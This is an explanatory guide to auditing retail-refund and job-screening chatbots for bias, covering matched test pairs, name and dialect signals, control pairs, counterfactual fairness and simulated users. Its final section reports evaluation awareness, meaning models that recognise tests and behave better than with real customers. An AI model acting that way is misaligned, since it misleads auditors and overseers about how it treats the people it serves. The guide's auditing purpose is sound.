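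For each group, the auditor then asks what in the chatbot's input could reveal that someone belongs to it. A user's accent, for example, is absent from a text chat. If the retailer removes names before the text reaches the model, changing the account name tests only whether the removal works, and the name may still get through in an email address or a signature. People also reveal identity indirectly, for example through what they like or celebrate. Neumann and colleagues tested such hints alongside outright statements, and for most of their models the hints changed the rankings more. An audit that uses only sentences like "I am a Muslim woman" could therefore miss much of the effect.

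A chatbot that takes spoken answers usually converts speech to text first, and transcription errors can later be mistaken for poor answers. In another example from the UK government, a supplier claims 97% accuracy for native English speakers, and a test on native and non-native speakers together gives 95%. The buyer proceeds because this beats its 90% benchmark. But the average could hide a result below 90% for non-native speakers. If they contributed a fifth of the words in the test, and the supplier's claim was right, accuracy for them was only 87%. The buyer should have asked for a separate figure for each group.

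Providers that monitor real applicants often guess gender or ethnicity from names, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) calls such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. In a test, the auditor doesn't have to guess these characteristics because they are set when the test applicants are created. The auditor can also create as many applicants as the analysis needs, including from groups that are rare in real data, such as older women with a stated disability.

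### Choosing scenarios

The best source of test scenarios is real conversations with the chatbot. A new chatbot has none, but the retailer can sample old customer emails, call notes and chats with staff, after removing personal details. An outside auditor without such records can use the sample questions that many companies publish for their chatbots, but these show the uses the company recommends and may leave out angry or confused customers.

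Sampling by frequency alone would spend most of the test on harmless requests. Mekky and colleagues weight fairness results by the severity of possible harm, giving the mildest of three tiers a weight of 1. The same idea works within one chatbot. The auditor multiplies each scenario's share of traffic by a harm weight and divides the tests in proportion to the results. Suppose the retailer plans 1,000 matched pairs and sets these weights:

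| Scenario | Share of traffic | Harm weight | Share × weight | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Routine refund | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Disputed refund | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 250 |

The weights are judgements, so the retailer should write down its reasons for them before testing. It should also set a minimum number of pairs for rare but serious cases, such as a false accusation of fraud, because this formula could otherwise assign them only a handful.

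Oversampling also distorts the overall result. Suppose the gap in favourable outcomes between two groups of customers is zero for order tracking, 1 percentage point for routine refunds and 8 points for disputed ones. The average gap across the 1,000 pairs is 2.45 points, but weighting by real traffic gives 1.1, which is what customers as a whole would experience. The 8-point gap is not visible in either figure, so the audit should report each scenario separately.

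Past traffic also leaves out customers who could not use the old system or gave up on it. Interviews with disability groups or complaints staff can suggest scenarios to add to the test.

### The two example systems

The table sets out the two invented chatbots. Any test results attributed to them are invented too.

| | Refund chatbot | Screening chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Find the order, apply the 30-day policy, offer a refund or voucher, pass disputes to staff | Ask about experience and shifts, score the answers, book an interview or reject |
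| Groups | Race, sex, age, disability, religion, speakers of different dialects | The same groups, plus combinations such as older women |
| Identity signals | Account name, stored memory, dialect, stated disability | Name, dialect, dates of past jobs, availability, stated disability, accent if answers are spoken |
| Worst outcomes | Refusal of a refund that is due, false suspicion of fraud, a customer who gives up | Rejection of a qualified applicant, refusal of a disability adjustment |

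### Where a gap can enter hiring

The hiring process needs to be mapped in more detail because an applicant passes through several decisions. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers. Its *Key findings* chapter reports that employers tended to automate the early stages, before applicants dealt directly with a person.

The first stage is outreach. If the warehouse advertises only through an app that few people over 50 use, most older workers will never open the chat, and test conversations won't show that they are missing. To find this problem, the auditor has to compare applicants with the local workforce.

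The next part to test is the fixed questions. Some employers use yes-or-no "kill questions" to automatically remove applicants who, for example, lack the legal right to work. A kill question about whether someone has driven a forklift "in the past twelve months" would remove a good driver returning from maternity leave. In the interview, the chatbot might ask Greg a follow-up question that lets him mention his two years of experience, but not ask Jamal. Their transcripts would then differ even though they have the same experience.

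The scoring step can add its own gap by treating missing evidence as failure. Zhao and Wei argue that such evidence should remain "unknown" instead of counting against the applicant. At the shortlist, a cut-off means that a single point can decide whether an applicant is interviewed or rejected.

As Zhao and Wei put it, even a perfect ranking step cannot help a qualified candidate who never reached it. Small disparities also multiply across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they reach the shortlist at about 73% of the men's rate. A ratio below 80% is a concern under the four-fifths rule, so the whole process would raise a concern even though no single stage does. The auditor should therefore test each stage on identical inputs, then run complete applications from start to finish.

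An audit of a public employment service shows how much an overall figure can hide. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, covering September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy. Staff searched for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, reviewed the results by hand and sent shortlists to employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

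The shortlists were less even. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the service shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76, while women were at no disadvantage for part-time jobs. The largest gender gap by age was among candidates aged 46 to 55, with 10.4% of women shortlisted and 13.3% of men. People aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data.

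These figures do not show what caused the gaps, because the data contained no qualifications or work experience and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the applicant pool, the platform and the staff. Data cleaning might even explain why older workers are missing. The same person could also appear in many records, so significance tests that treat the records as independent probably overstate the certainty. Even so, the gaps are large enough to justify checking results by job type, pay and combinations of traits. Unlike this audit, a pre-deployment test can send equally qualified applicants through one stage at a time.

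Barcelona Activa did not record its search terms, the candidates its search excluded or its reasons for shortlisting, which made a later investigation harder. An employer using a screening chatbot should log the equivalent information from the start: the questions asked, the applicants removed at each stage and the score for each answer.

### When the vendor withholds access

TalentClue's ranking method was secret even from the agency that used it. Chatbot buyers often face the same problem. ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* states that organisations are responsible for the tools they use to process personal information, even if they did not build them. It suggests running trials and asking developers which groups their training data covered, what bias they have found and what fairness tests they have run.

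A buyer that can only send messages can still compare replies, refunds, rejections, handovers and the number of messages each customer needs. It can also change the parts it controls, such as its own instructions and help articles, and see whether a gap between groups shrinks. It usually cannot tell which hidden part caused the gap, or detect a difference in scores that never changes a visible outcome. Neumann and colleagues warn that asking the chatbot to recite its instructions is not a reliable way to find out.

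If manual testing is too slow, the buyer can build a copy of the chatbot and run automated tests on it. Harvey and colleagues advise this only when the auditor knows the underlying model and its system prompt and can query the model directly. If the copy lacks the original's filters, the auditor should not use it to judge anything those filters affect. The auditor must then run a small test on the real product to confirm that the copy behaves like it, as the researchers did with their copy of Rufus.

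Buyers are better off settling access before they sign. Galdón-Clavell recommends making documentation, evaluation results and operational data a condition of purchase. For a chatbot, the contract should also provide test accounts, scores for individual answers and notice of model updates. If a vendor refuses even test accounts, the buyer has no safe way to test before launch, and an employer in that position should choose another product.

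## How do you build test pairs that differ only in identity?

An auditor writes a case that reveals nothing about who the person is. The auditor then copies it, adds one identity signal to each copy, checks that nothing else has changed, and tests whether people read the signal as intended.

### From a neutral case to a pair

For the refund chatbot, a neutral case might read, "My kettle came nine days ago and the lid is cracked. Can I get my money back?" The message contains the facts that the returns policy depends on and nothing about the customer. The auditor sets up two test accounts with identical order histories, one for Emily Walsh and one for Lakisha Washington. The email addresses must change with the names; otherwise, one account might show the chatbot two names. A script can make these substitutions, and a file comparison will confirm that nothing else differs.

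Some cases should involve a customer who is not owed a refund. If the kettle arrived 33 days ago, neither customer is entitled to one under the 30-day policy. A chatbot that makes an exception for Emily but not for Lakisha would pass every test in which both were within the 30 days. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) includes unqualified applicants in its hiring tests for a similar reason.

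The applicant's answer, "I drove a forklift for two years and can work any shift except Sunday mornings," suggests churchgoing because it keeps Sunday mornings free. For a test of names, the auditor should cut the exception. For a test of religion, the auditor should keep it and add a different reason to each copy, such as church in one and coaching a children's football team in the other, so that both applicants are available for exactly the same shifts. The auditor should use several secular reasons, because any one of them might happen to be unusually appealing.

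A file comparison is not enough when an identity signal changes the wording of a message. People who do not know the purpose of the test can read both versions and say whether the facts, request, politeness and urgency are the same. For job applications, a recruiter can score both answers with the identity signal masked. Yashwant and colleagues suggest checking for unintended differences with the ranking system they are auditing, but that check is inconclusive because a difference in scores could come from either a weaker answer or the bias the audit is looking for.

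The last step is to show each version to a panel of raters and ask what they assume about the writer's race, sex, age, education and class. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome after running a survey. Weinberger (2023) recounts in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that these names were disproportionately African-American, but respondents did not perceive them that way. The study would have understated discrimination if it had kept them.

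Language models can act as raters too. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of bias in AI agents, four models assigned every name to the intended race. This helps show that a system can detect the race a name is meant to signal. Model ratings do not replace the human panel, because an audit draws conclusions about real groups of people, and a model might respond to a caricature that no member of the group would recognise.

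A language model can also write the neutral cases, but it should not come from the same family as the model under test. Yashwant and colleagues recommend this because a model may favour text in its own style. If it scores all such answers generously, most applicants clear the cut-off and the test misses a real gap between groups. A shared stereotype can also lead the auditor to create a gap. A model that writes Jamal's answer from scratch may make it slightly weaker than Greg's, and a related model may then mark it down. Writing one neutral answer and inserting the names by script prevents this. If a vendor will not reveal which model its chatbot uses, people should write the cases.

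### Names

Names are the easiest signal to swap, but they also suggest things other than race and sex. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race, and the results depended heavily on the sentence. Filling a blank is a very different task from deciding whether to grant a refund, but an auditor who compares a common White name with a rare Black one may still be measuring the effect of popularity.

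Class is harder to separate from race. One of the four models in *AgentFairBench* classified 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while another classified none of them that way. No model classified any White name as lower in status. A gap between how a chatbot treats Emily and Lakisha could therefore reflect assumed class. To check, the auditor can add a third set of names that raters perceive as White and working-class. If the chatbot treats these customers like Emily, class is an unlikely explanation. If it treats them like Lakisha, class may explain much of the gap, but customers with names like Lakisha are still treated worse.

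An association in the model need not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction for a model that links a surname with an elite university. The audit therefore has to measure refund and interview decisions, and use the ratings only to choose names.

If the test uses only one name per group, any effect specific to that name looks like an effect of race. The auditor might instead use 20 names for each group, matched for popularity and typical decade of birth, and assign them to cases at random. Recording the name used in each case lets the auditor check later whether one or two names account for the whole gap. The names also have to suit the place where the chatbot will be used, so a list drawn from American voter records would be a poor choice for a retailer in Leeds.

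Even a good set of names tests only one signal of identity. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested devalued text in African American English. It warns that an audit that tests only hiring judgements about names could make the same models look unbiased, or even biased in favour of minorities, perhaps because developers have corrected the more visible problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that compared different signals of the same group over 14.8 million prompts. The signals' effects overlapped only partly, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal used.

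### Dialect and accent

Changing a dialect means rewriting the message, which makes it easy to accidentally change something else. Harvey and colleagues found such accidental changes in a widely used dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with online crowdworkers' "translations" into Standard American English. Earlier researchers had used the pairs to show that language models associate African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime.

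The crowdworkers had instructions to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and delete emoticons, so the translations were more formal than the originals. One translation changes "ppl" to "people" and writes out the contractions, which has little to do with dialect. Workers were also supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the translation. Models tend to answer abusive text more negatively, so dialect may not be the cause of a harsher response to the original.

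Harvey and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments, so they did not show how much of the measured bias came from these differences. They did find dialect bias in Amazon's Rufus using text built another way, so its existence is not in serious doubt. But a vendor accused of bias based on these tweets could reasonably argue that the result may come from the other differences between them.

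They regard text written by speakers of the dialect as the best material. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired speakers of African American English to rewrite more than 1,200 questions from existing tests, including mathematics and programming questions. A retailer's messages are much simpler. The retailer could ask speakers to rewrite the neutral message, which keeps the pair close, or give them only the facts about the kettle and ask them to write as they would to a shop. The second method produces more natural text but needs many writers in both groups, because any two people differ in tone and detail. Asking a language model to imitate the dialect is worse than either method, since models exaggerate its features.

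If hiring speakers is impossible, software can convert the text by rule. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a converter for 50 English dialects, built from a database that linguists compiled. The program analyses the grammar of a standard English sentence and applies up to 189 rules, each adding one dialect feature. It always adds features that are obligatory in the dialect, adds those of middling frequency 60% of the time and rare ones 30%, and leaves out the rest.

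One such feature, common in African American English, is the omission of "is". In the refund message, this changes "the lid is cracked" to "the lid cracked", which could mean that the lid cracked after delivery. If the chatbot then asks Lakisha what happened to it, the reason may be that the facts changed. The auditor should revise the neutral case so that every version starts from "the lid is broken". Omitting "is" then produces "the lid broken", which keeps the original meaning.

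Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and judged each accurate more than 81% of the time, and most of them more than 95%. Whole sentences were accurate less often because errors accumulate. Speakers accepted 82.7% of converted questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes more changes per sentence. If a sentence needs five changes and each is right 92% of the time, all five would be right in about 66% of sentences. Only one of the recruited speakers spoke urban African American English.

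The converted text also made models look somewhat worse than they were. On a reading test, one model scored 81.8 in standard English, 76.1 in converted Indian English, and 77.7 after speakers corrected the conversions. The errors and the density of dialect features therefore increased the measured drop from 4.1 points to 5.7.

Dialects that differ little from the standard can cause the opposite error, pairs that don't differ at all. When the program converted questions into Chicano English, it changed only 21.6% of them. At that rate, nearly 800 of 1,000 test pairs would contain identical messages, and including them would make any gap look much smaller. The auditor should therefore report how many pairs differ. In Appalachian English, by contrast, some questions picked up so many dialect features that they lost their meaning, and Harvey and colleagues had to generate them again.

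Multi-VALUE is also limited because it changes grammar but hardly any vocabulary, and because its rules come from linguists' records of speech, which may differ from how people write. Harvey and colleagues conclude that a test with converted text can show bias against text in African American English, but not bias against Black Americans. They also advise against using such tools for audits that are part of a system's development, where real speakers should take part. Many pre-release audits are of this kind. A retailer could still use the converter to find grammatical features that its chatbot handles badly, and then have real speakers write the test cases used to decide on release.

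If applicants can speak their answers, the auditor should record several speakers of each accent, because any one person may sound unusually confident or tired. They should all read the same script at a similar pace into the same microphone. Someone who can speak in both accents can record both halves of a pair, as long as native speakers of each agree that neither sounds like an imitation. The auditor should also submit a correct written transcript of every recording. If the gap between accents disappears when the system is given transcripts instead of recordings, it comes from the way the system handles sound.

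### Age and disability

Age is hard to change on its own because older people usually have more experience. Yashwant and colleagues count years of experience among their signals of age, but experience is also a qualification. A cleaner signal is a passing remark such as "I turned 58 in March", changed to 28 in the other copy.

If two test applicants, aged 28 and 58, each list two years of forklift driving and no other work, the short record is unremarkable for the younger one but raises the question of what the older one did before. The auditor can keep the records identical or give the older applicant the longer work history that most people of that age have. Keeping them identical tests whether the chatbot responds to age when the stated record is the same. Adding the longer history is more realistic, but the applicants then differ in experience as well as age. Both versions are worth running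 if the auditor reports their results separately.

For disability, the two copies should describe the same practical situation. One customer writes, "I'm typing slowly because of a tremor", and the other, "I'm typing slowly because I'm on a bus." If only one message gave a reason, the two would also differ in length and amount of personal detail. An applicant might mention a hearing aid in one copy and glasses in the other. A back injury would be a poor choice for a warehouse job because it could affect the applicant's ability to do the work.

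When a test pair differs by disability, the right replies may differ too. A chatbot that offers a customer with a tremor more time or a phone call may be doing what disability law requires. The auditor therefore has to write down before the test which differences would be acceptable.

If two versions of a case differ in several signals, the auditor can't tell which one caused a gap. Each of the nine variants that Yashwant and colleagues created differs from the neutral version in two to four ways, so a low score for a disabled woman who lives far away could have several causes. Combinations still matter, because a chatbot may treat older women worse than its treatment of women and of older people would suggest. To check, the auditor needs four versions of each case: a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman.

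### Control pairs

Two conversations can end differently for reasons unrelated to identity. Suppose the retailer runs 500 pairs that compare a White name with a Black name, and the two customers get different outcomes in 40 of them. To interpret that number, the retailer needs to know how often outcomes differ when the identity stays the same.

The simplest control is to send the same message from the same account twice. If 22 of 500 such pairs also disagree, many of the 40 disagreements are due to randomness in how the model generates text. A second control compares two names from the same group, such as Emily and Anne. If 31 of those pairs disagree, then changing the name changes some decisions even when the group stays the same. The auditor should run this control for Black names too, because the chatbot may be less consistent with them.

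The direction of the disagreements also matters. If Emily did better in 20 of the 40 pairs and Lakisha in the other 20, there is no sign of racial bias, although the chatbot is unreliable. If Emily did better in 35, that is a strong sign of bias, even though 40 is not far above 31. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found the first pattern in résumé summaries written by language models. The wording varied with the name on the résumé and made later hiring judgements less stable, but no group was consistently worse off.

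Adding a version of the test conversation without a name shows which customer the chatbot treats unusually. Suppose Emily gets a refund in 92% of cases, an unnamed customer in 91% and Lakisha in 84%. The chatbot then appears to penalise Lakisha, and the retailer should look for the reason in her conversations. If the unnamed customer also got a refund in 84% of cases, it would seem more likely that the chatbot favours Emily. This baseline is imperfect because the chatbot may treat a missing name as suspicious or assume an identity for the customer.

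The form of the question must stay the same throughout. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Switching between ratings and rankings affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

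### Counterfactual fairness

It is easy to confuse a matched-pair test with a test of counterfactual fairness, a stricter idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every possible decision y and every other group a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

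Here A is the protected trait, X is everything else known about the person, Ŷ is the decision, and U stands for background facts that the trait did not cause. The arrow means "set to". You first infer the background facts from what is known about the person, then change the trait and everything it influences, and work out the new decision.

"Counterfactual Fairness" uses car insurance as an example. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. A matched pair would not reveal this, because two customers with the same red car and different names pay the same price. The pricing still violates counterfactual fairness, because the same driver would have been less likely to choose a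 red car had they been of another race.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) describes the two approaches as changing the trait with all else equal, and changing the trait along with whatever depends on it. The second needs a causal model of how, for example, race affects a person's schooling and past jobs. Few employers could defend such a model in court. Matched pairs, which change only the trait, don't need one, though they measure a narrower effect.

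### Can anyone switch race alone?

A deeper objection is that "all else equal" makes no sense for race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is a social category made up of the history and meanings attached to being Black or White, rather than a separate attribute like freckles, and that those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person.

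Kohler-Hausmann's example is a high-school diploma. A researcher gives a Black and a White applicant the same diploma to make them seem equally educated. But segregation has left many American cities with worse schools in Black neighbourhoods, and an employer who knows this may take the same diploma to mean less for the Black applicant. Naming a mostly White school for both might raise other assumptions about the Black applicant. Whatever the researcher does, the two applicants are equal only on paper, so the study does not isolate the effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann still considers such studies valuable. In her view, they reveal discrimination because they rest on a moral judgement that these two applicants ought to be treated the same.

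Weinberger replies that the experiment changes a signal of race, not anyone's race, and that the signal is informative because it goes with the category outside the experiment. He adapts an example of Kohler-Hausmann's in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. If a commoner puts on a cape and others now step aside for her, the test has shown that people treat Royals differently, even though the cape does not make her a Royal or explain why Royals have privileges.

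The reply is convincing for a chatbot audit, which only has to establish whether the system responds to signals of identity. The chatbot receives only the applicant's text and account data. Still, Kohler-Hausmann's objection should affect how the auditor reports the result. The test can support the claim that "the chatbot refused more refunds to customers with names that raters read as Black," but not the claim that "race caused 3% of refusals." Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since questioned the common view that the effect of race is simply the effect of perceived race.

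Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that a study can measure a causal effect of race without holding everything else equal, though he finds that both sides of the debate assume otherwise. Comparing people who have the traits typical of their groups also measures a causal effect, but it answers a different question. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He found no preference when all other traits were equal, but he found one when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

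An auditor faces the same choice with the 58-year-old applicant, who can have either two years of experience or a typical career. Strict pairs are better evidence of disparate treatment, because the employer cannot point to another difference between the applicants. For the refund chatbot, a version that combines a name, a dialect and a typical way of making a request may be closer to what customers experience. The auditor should report which comparison they made and why.

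### Why clean pairs can hide disparate impact

Testing with matched names cannot reveal the penalty for declining Sunday shifts or the effects of other neutral-looking rules. Suppose the screening chatbot deducts points for any gap of more than six months between jobs, and more women than men have such gaps because they have looked after children. Two applications that differ only in name would have the same gap and lose the same points, so the test would not detect the rule's greater effect on women.

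| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 10% | 40% |
| Selection rate with a gap | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate without a gap | 60% | 60% |
| Overall selection rate | 55% | 40% |

Greg and Emily get the same result whenever both have a gap or neither does, but the impact ratio is 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) observed a similar effect in census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being hired. Barach replaced each person's protected traits with those of the favoured group, rescored the person and corrected the decisions that had changed. The impact ratio improved substantially but stayed below four-fifths, because features that counted as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were correlated with the protected traits.

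To detect the problem before release, the auditor needs a second set of test applicants whose work histories differ between groups as they do among real applicants. In the warehouse example, the auditor would give employment gaps to 40% of the women and 10% of the men, then compare how many of each the chatbot advances.

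## How do you test a whole conversation?

A refund usually takes several messages, and the auditor cannot record Emily's conversation and replay her messages under Lakisha's name. Suppose the chatbot offers Emily a refund at once and she writes, "Great, thank you," but it asks Lakisha for a photo of the broken lid. If the auditor then sends "Great, thank you" from Lakisha's account, the message makes no sense, and the auditor cannot learn from the chatbot's next reply how it would treat a real customer.

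The auditor can give both customers the same kettle, the same goal and the same rules, such as turning down a voucher once before accepting it, and let their messages differ. Any difference in their later messages then comes from differences in the chatbot's replies. The auditor can compare how the two conversations ended and how long they took.

### Four designs

| Design | Realism | Control | Cost |
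|---|---|---|---|
| First reply only | Low, because it misses everything later | Very high | Very low |
| Fixed script | Low to moderate | High | Low once someone has written the script |
| Simulated user | Moderate, but uncertain until checked against people | Moderate | Low |
| Paid human testers | High | Low, because no two people write alike | High |

The simplest design is to send the opening message and stop at the first reply, much as Eloundou and colleagues compared replies to the same request under different user names. This would catch a demand for a photo in the first reply, but it would miss a chatbot that starts politely with everyone and later passes one group of customers to a slow queue.

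OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test later replies by removing one of an older model's replies from a real conversation and having the new model write a replacement. The retailer could do this with old customer chats, stopping each one just after the customer turns down a voucher and changing only the name. But because the earlier part of the conversation stays as it was, the method cannot detect small differences that would have built up from the start.

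A fixed script supplies the customer's later messages too. The script needs branches because the chatbot may ask its questions in an unexpected order. If the chatbot asks for the order number, the customer gives it. If the chatbot offers a voucher, the customer asks for a refund, then accepts the voucher if the chatbot offers it again. Both customers use the same words whenever they reach the same point. When the chatbot asks something the script doesn't cover, the auditor should write an answer, add it for both customers and run the pair again. Discarding those conversations could remove the cases in which the chatbot treated one customer oddly.

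A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer or applicant. It is given a situation and a goal and writes its own messages, so it can respond to anything the chatbot asks. It can also hold thousands of conversations overnight. Two studies from 2026 examined whether such conversations resemble real ones by comparing them with conversations held by people.

### Simulated users and real people

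*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) uses retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a chatbot serves customers and changes their orders with software tools. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive if there are several. The chatbot succeeds if it leaves the order database exactly right and gives the customer all the required information.

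The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both chatbot and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three each at success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. People attempted four tasks each, with GPT-4o still playing the chatbot. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, in three age groups. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American English speakers, which had 22. The researchers replaced customers' names with codes such as "b63" so that the chatbot could respond only to what people wrote.

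To measure how far the simulation misjudged each group, they calculated a calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero means the simulation predicted the success rate correctly at every level.

| Age of US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, African American English | Calibration error, Standard (points) | Calibration error, African American (points) |
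|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The success rate was 50% with simulated users, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The simulation overestimated the success rate of the oldest African American English speakers by nearly 17 points. The difference between the two dialects remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In the other countries, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, with calibration errors of 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

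An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel out. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that simulated users had always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, since five runs are too few to estimate a task's success rate reliably. But all groups drew on the same 18 tasks, so unreliable estimates do not easily explain why the simulation was worse for some groups than for others.

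It is less clear how much of the dialect gap the chatbot caused. Race and dialect varied together, and participants also made mistakes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure mainly to the user in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated users. GPT-4o took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American English and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. It may have misinterpreted what the speakers of African American English wrote, or those speakers may have misunderstood the task. An auditor who finds a gap like this has to read the transcripts to determine the cause.

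In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 on 165 τ-bench tasks that included airline bookings. When 451 people in the United States played the customer, the chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of tasks. When 31 different models played the customer instead, most of the general-purpose ones produced a higher success rate than people did, up to 77.8%. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower rates, but the researchers attribute this to trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

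The customers simulated by GPT-4o were too cooperative. Only 1% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and they used polite expressions about three times as often. In one task, the chatbot asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the lookup failed, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, a participant who got the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulated customer apologised and asked the chatbot to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

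Real customers may be harder to serve than even these participants, because the researchers kept only conversations in which, according to a language model, people had played their roles properly. The benchmark's definition of success is also strict. Participants thought 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures had succeeded, so a retailer should not treat either study's success rates as a measure of customer satisfaction.

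### How a cooperative customer hides a gap

A chatbot is most likely to treat people differently when it has to interpret an unclear message or respond to a complaint. If a simulated customer gives the order number, delivery date and reason for the refund at the start, the chatbot has little to interpret.

Suppose the refund chatbot resolves 95% of clear requests, whether customers write in Standard American English or African American English. It resolves 80% of unclear requests in Standard American English, but only 60% of those in African American English. If 40% of real requests are unclear, the gap in overall resolution rates is 8 percentage points. If only 5% of the simulated requests are unclear, the same chatbot shows a gap of 1 point, which the retailer could easily dismiss as noise.

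Simulated customers who never argue cause a similar problem. A chatbot might give Emily a refund when she objects to a voucher but just offer Lakisha the voucher again, and the auditor will see this only if both customers object.

A simulated user can also create a gap that doesn't come from how the chatbot treats the name. If its instructions say it is called Lakisha, it may write differently from one called Emily, and the chatbot may be responding to the writing instead of the name. The auditor should give the simulated user only the facts and the goal, and put the name in the test account. The software should also replace the name in the chatbot's replies with a neutral label before passing them to the simulated user, since a greeting like "Hi Lakisha" would reveal it.

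Changing a simulated user's instructions to correct excessive cooperation has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical local name and a city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6. Zhou and colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The model became less polite but also too uncertain, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

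Choosing a stronger model to play the customer does not reliably help either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how realistically it played the customer, except within the GPT series. The choice of model still affects the results. On the full set of retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor should use at least two models from different developers and check whether they show the same gap. If they do, the gap is less likely to be a quirk of one model, but all the models may still be too cooperative.

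### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to that summary, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

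Anthropic's models show a similar trend. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

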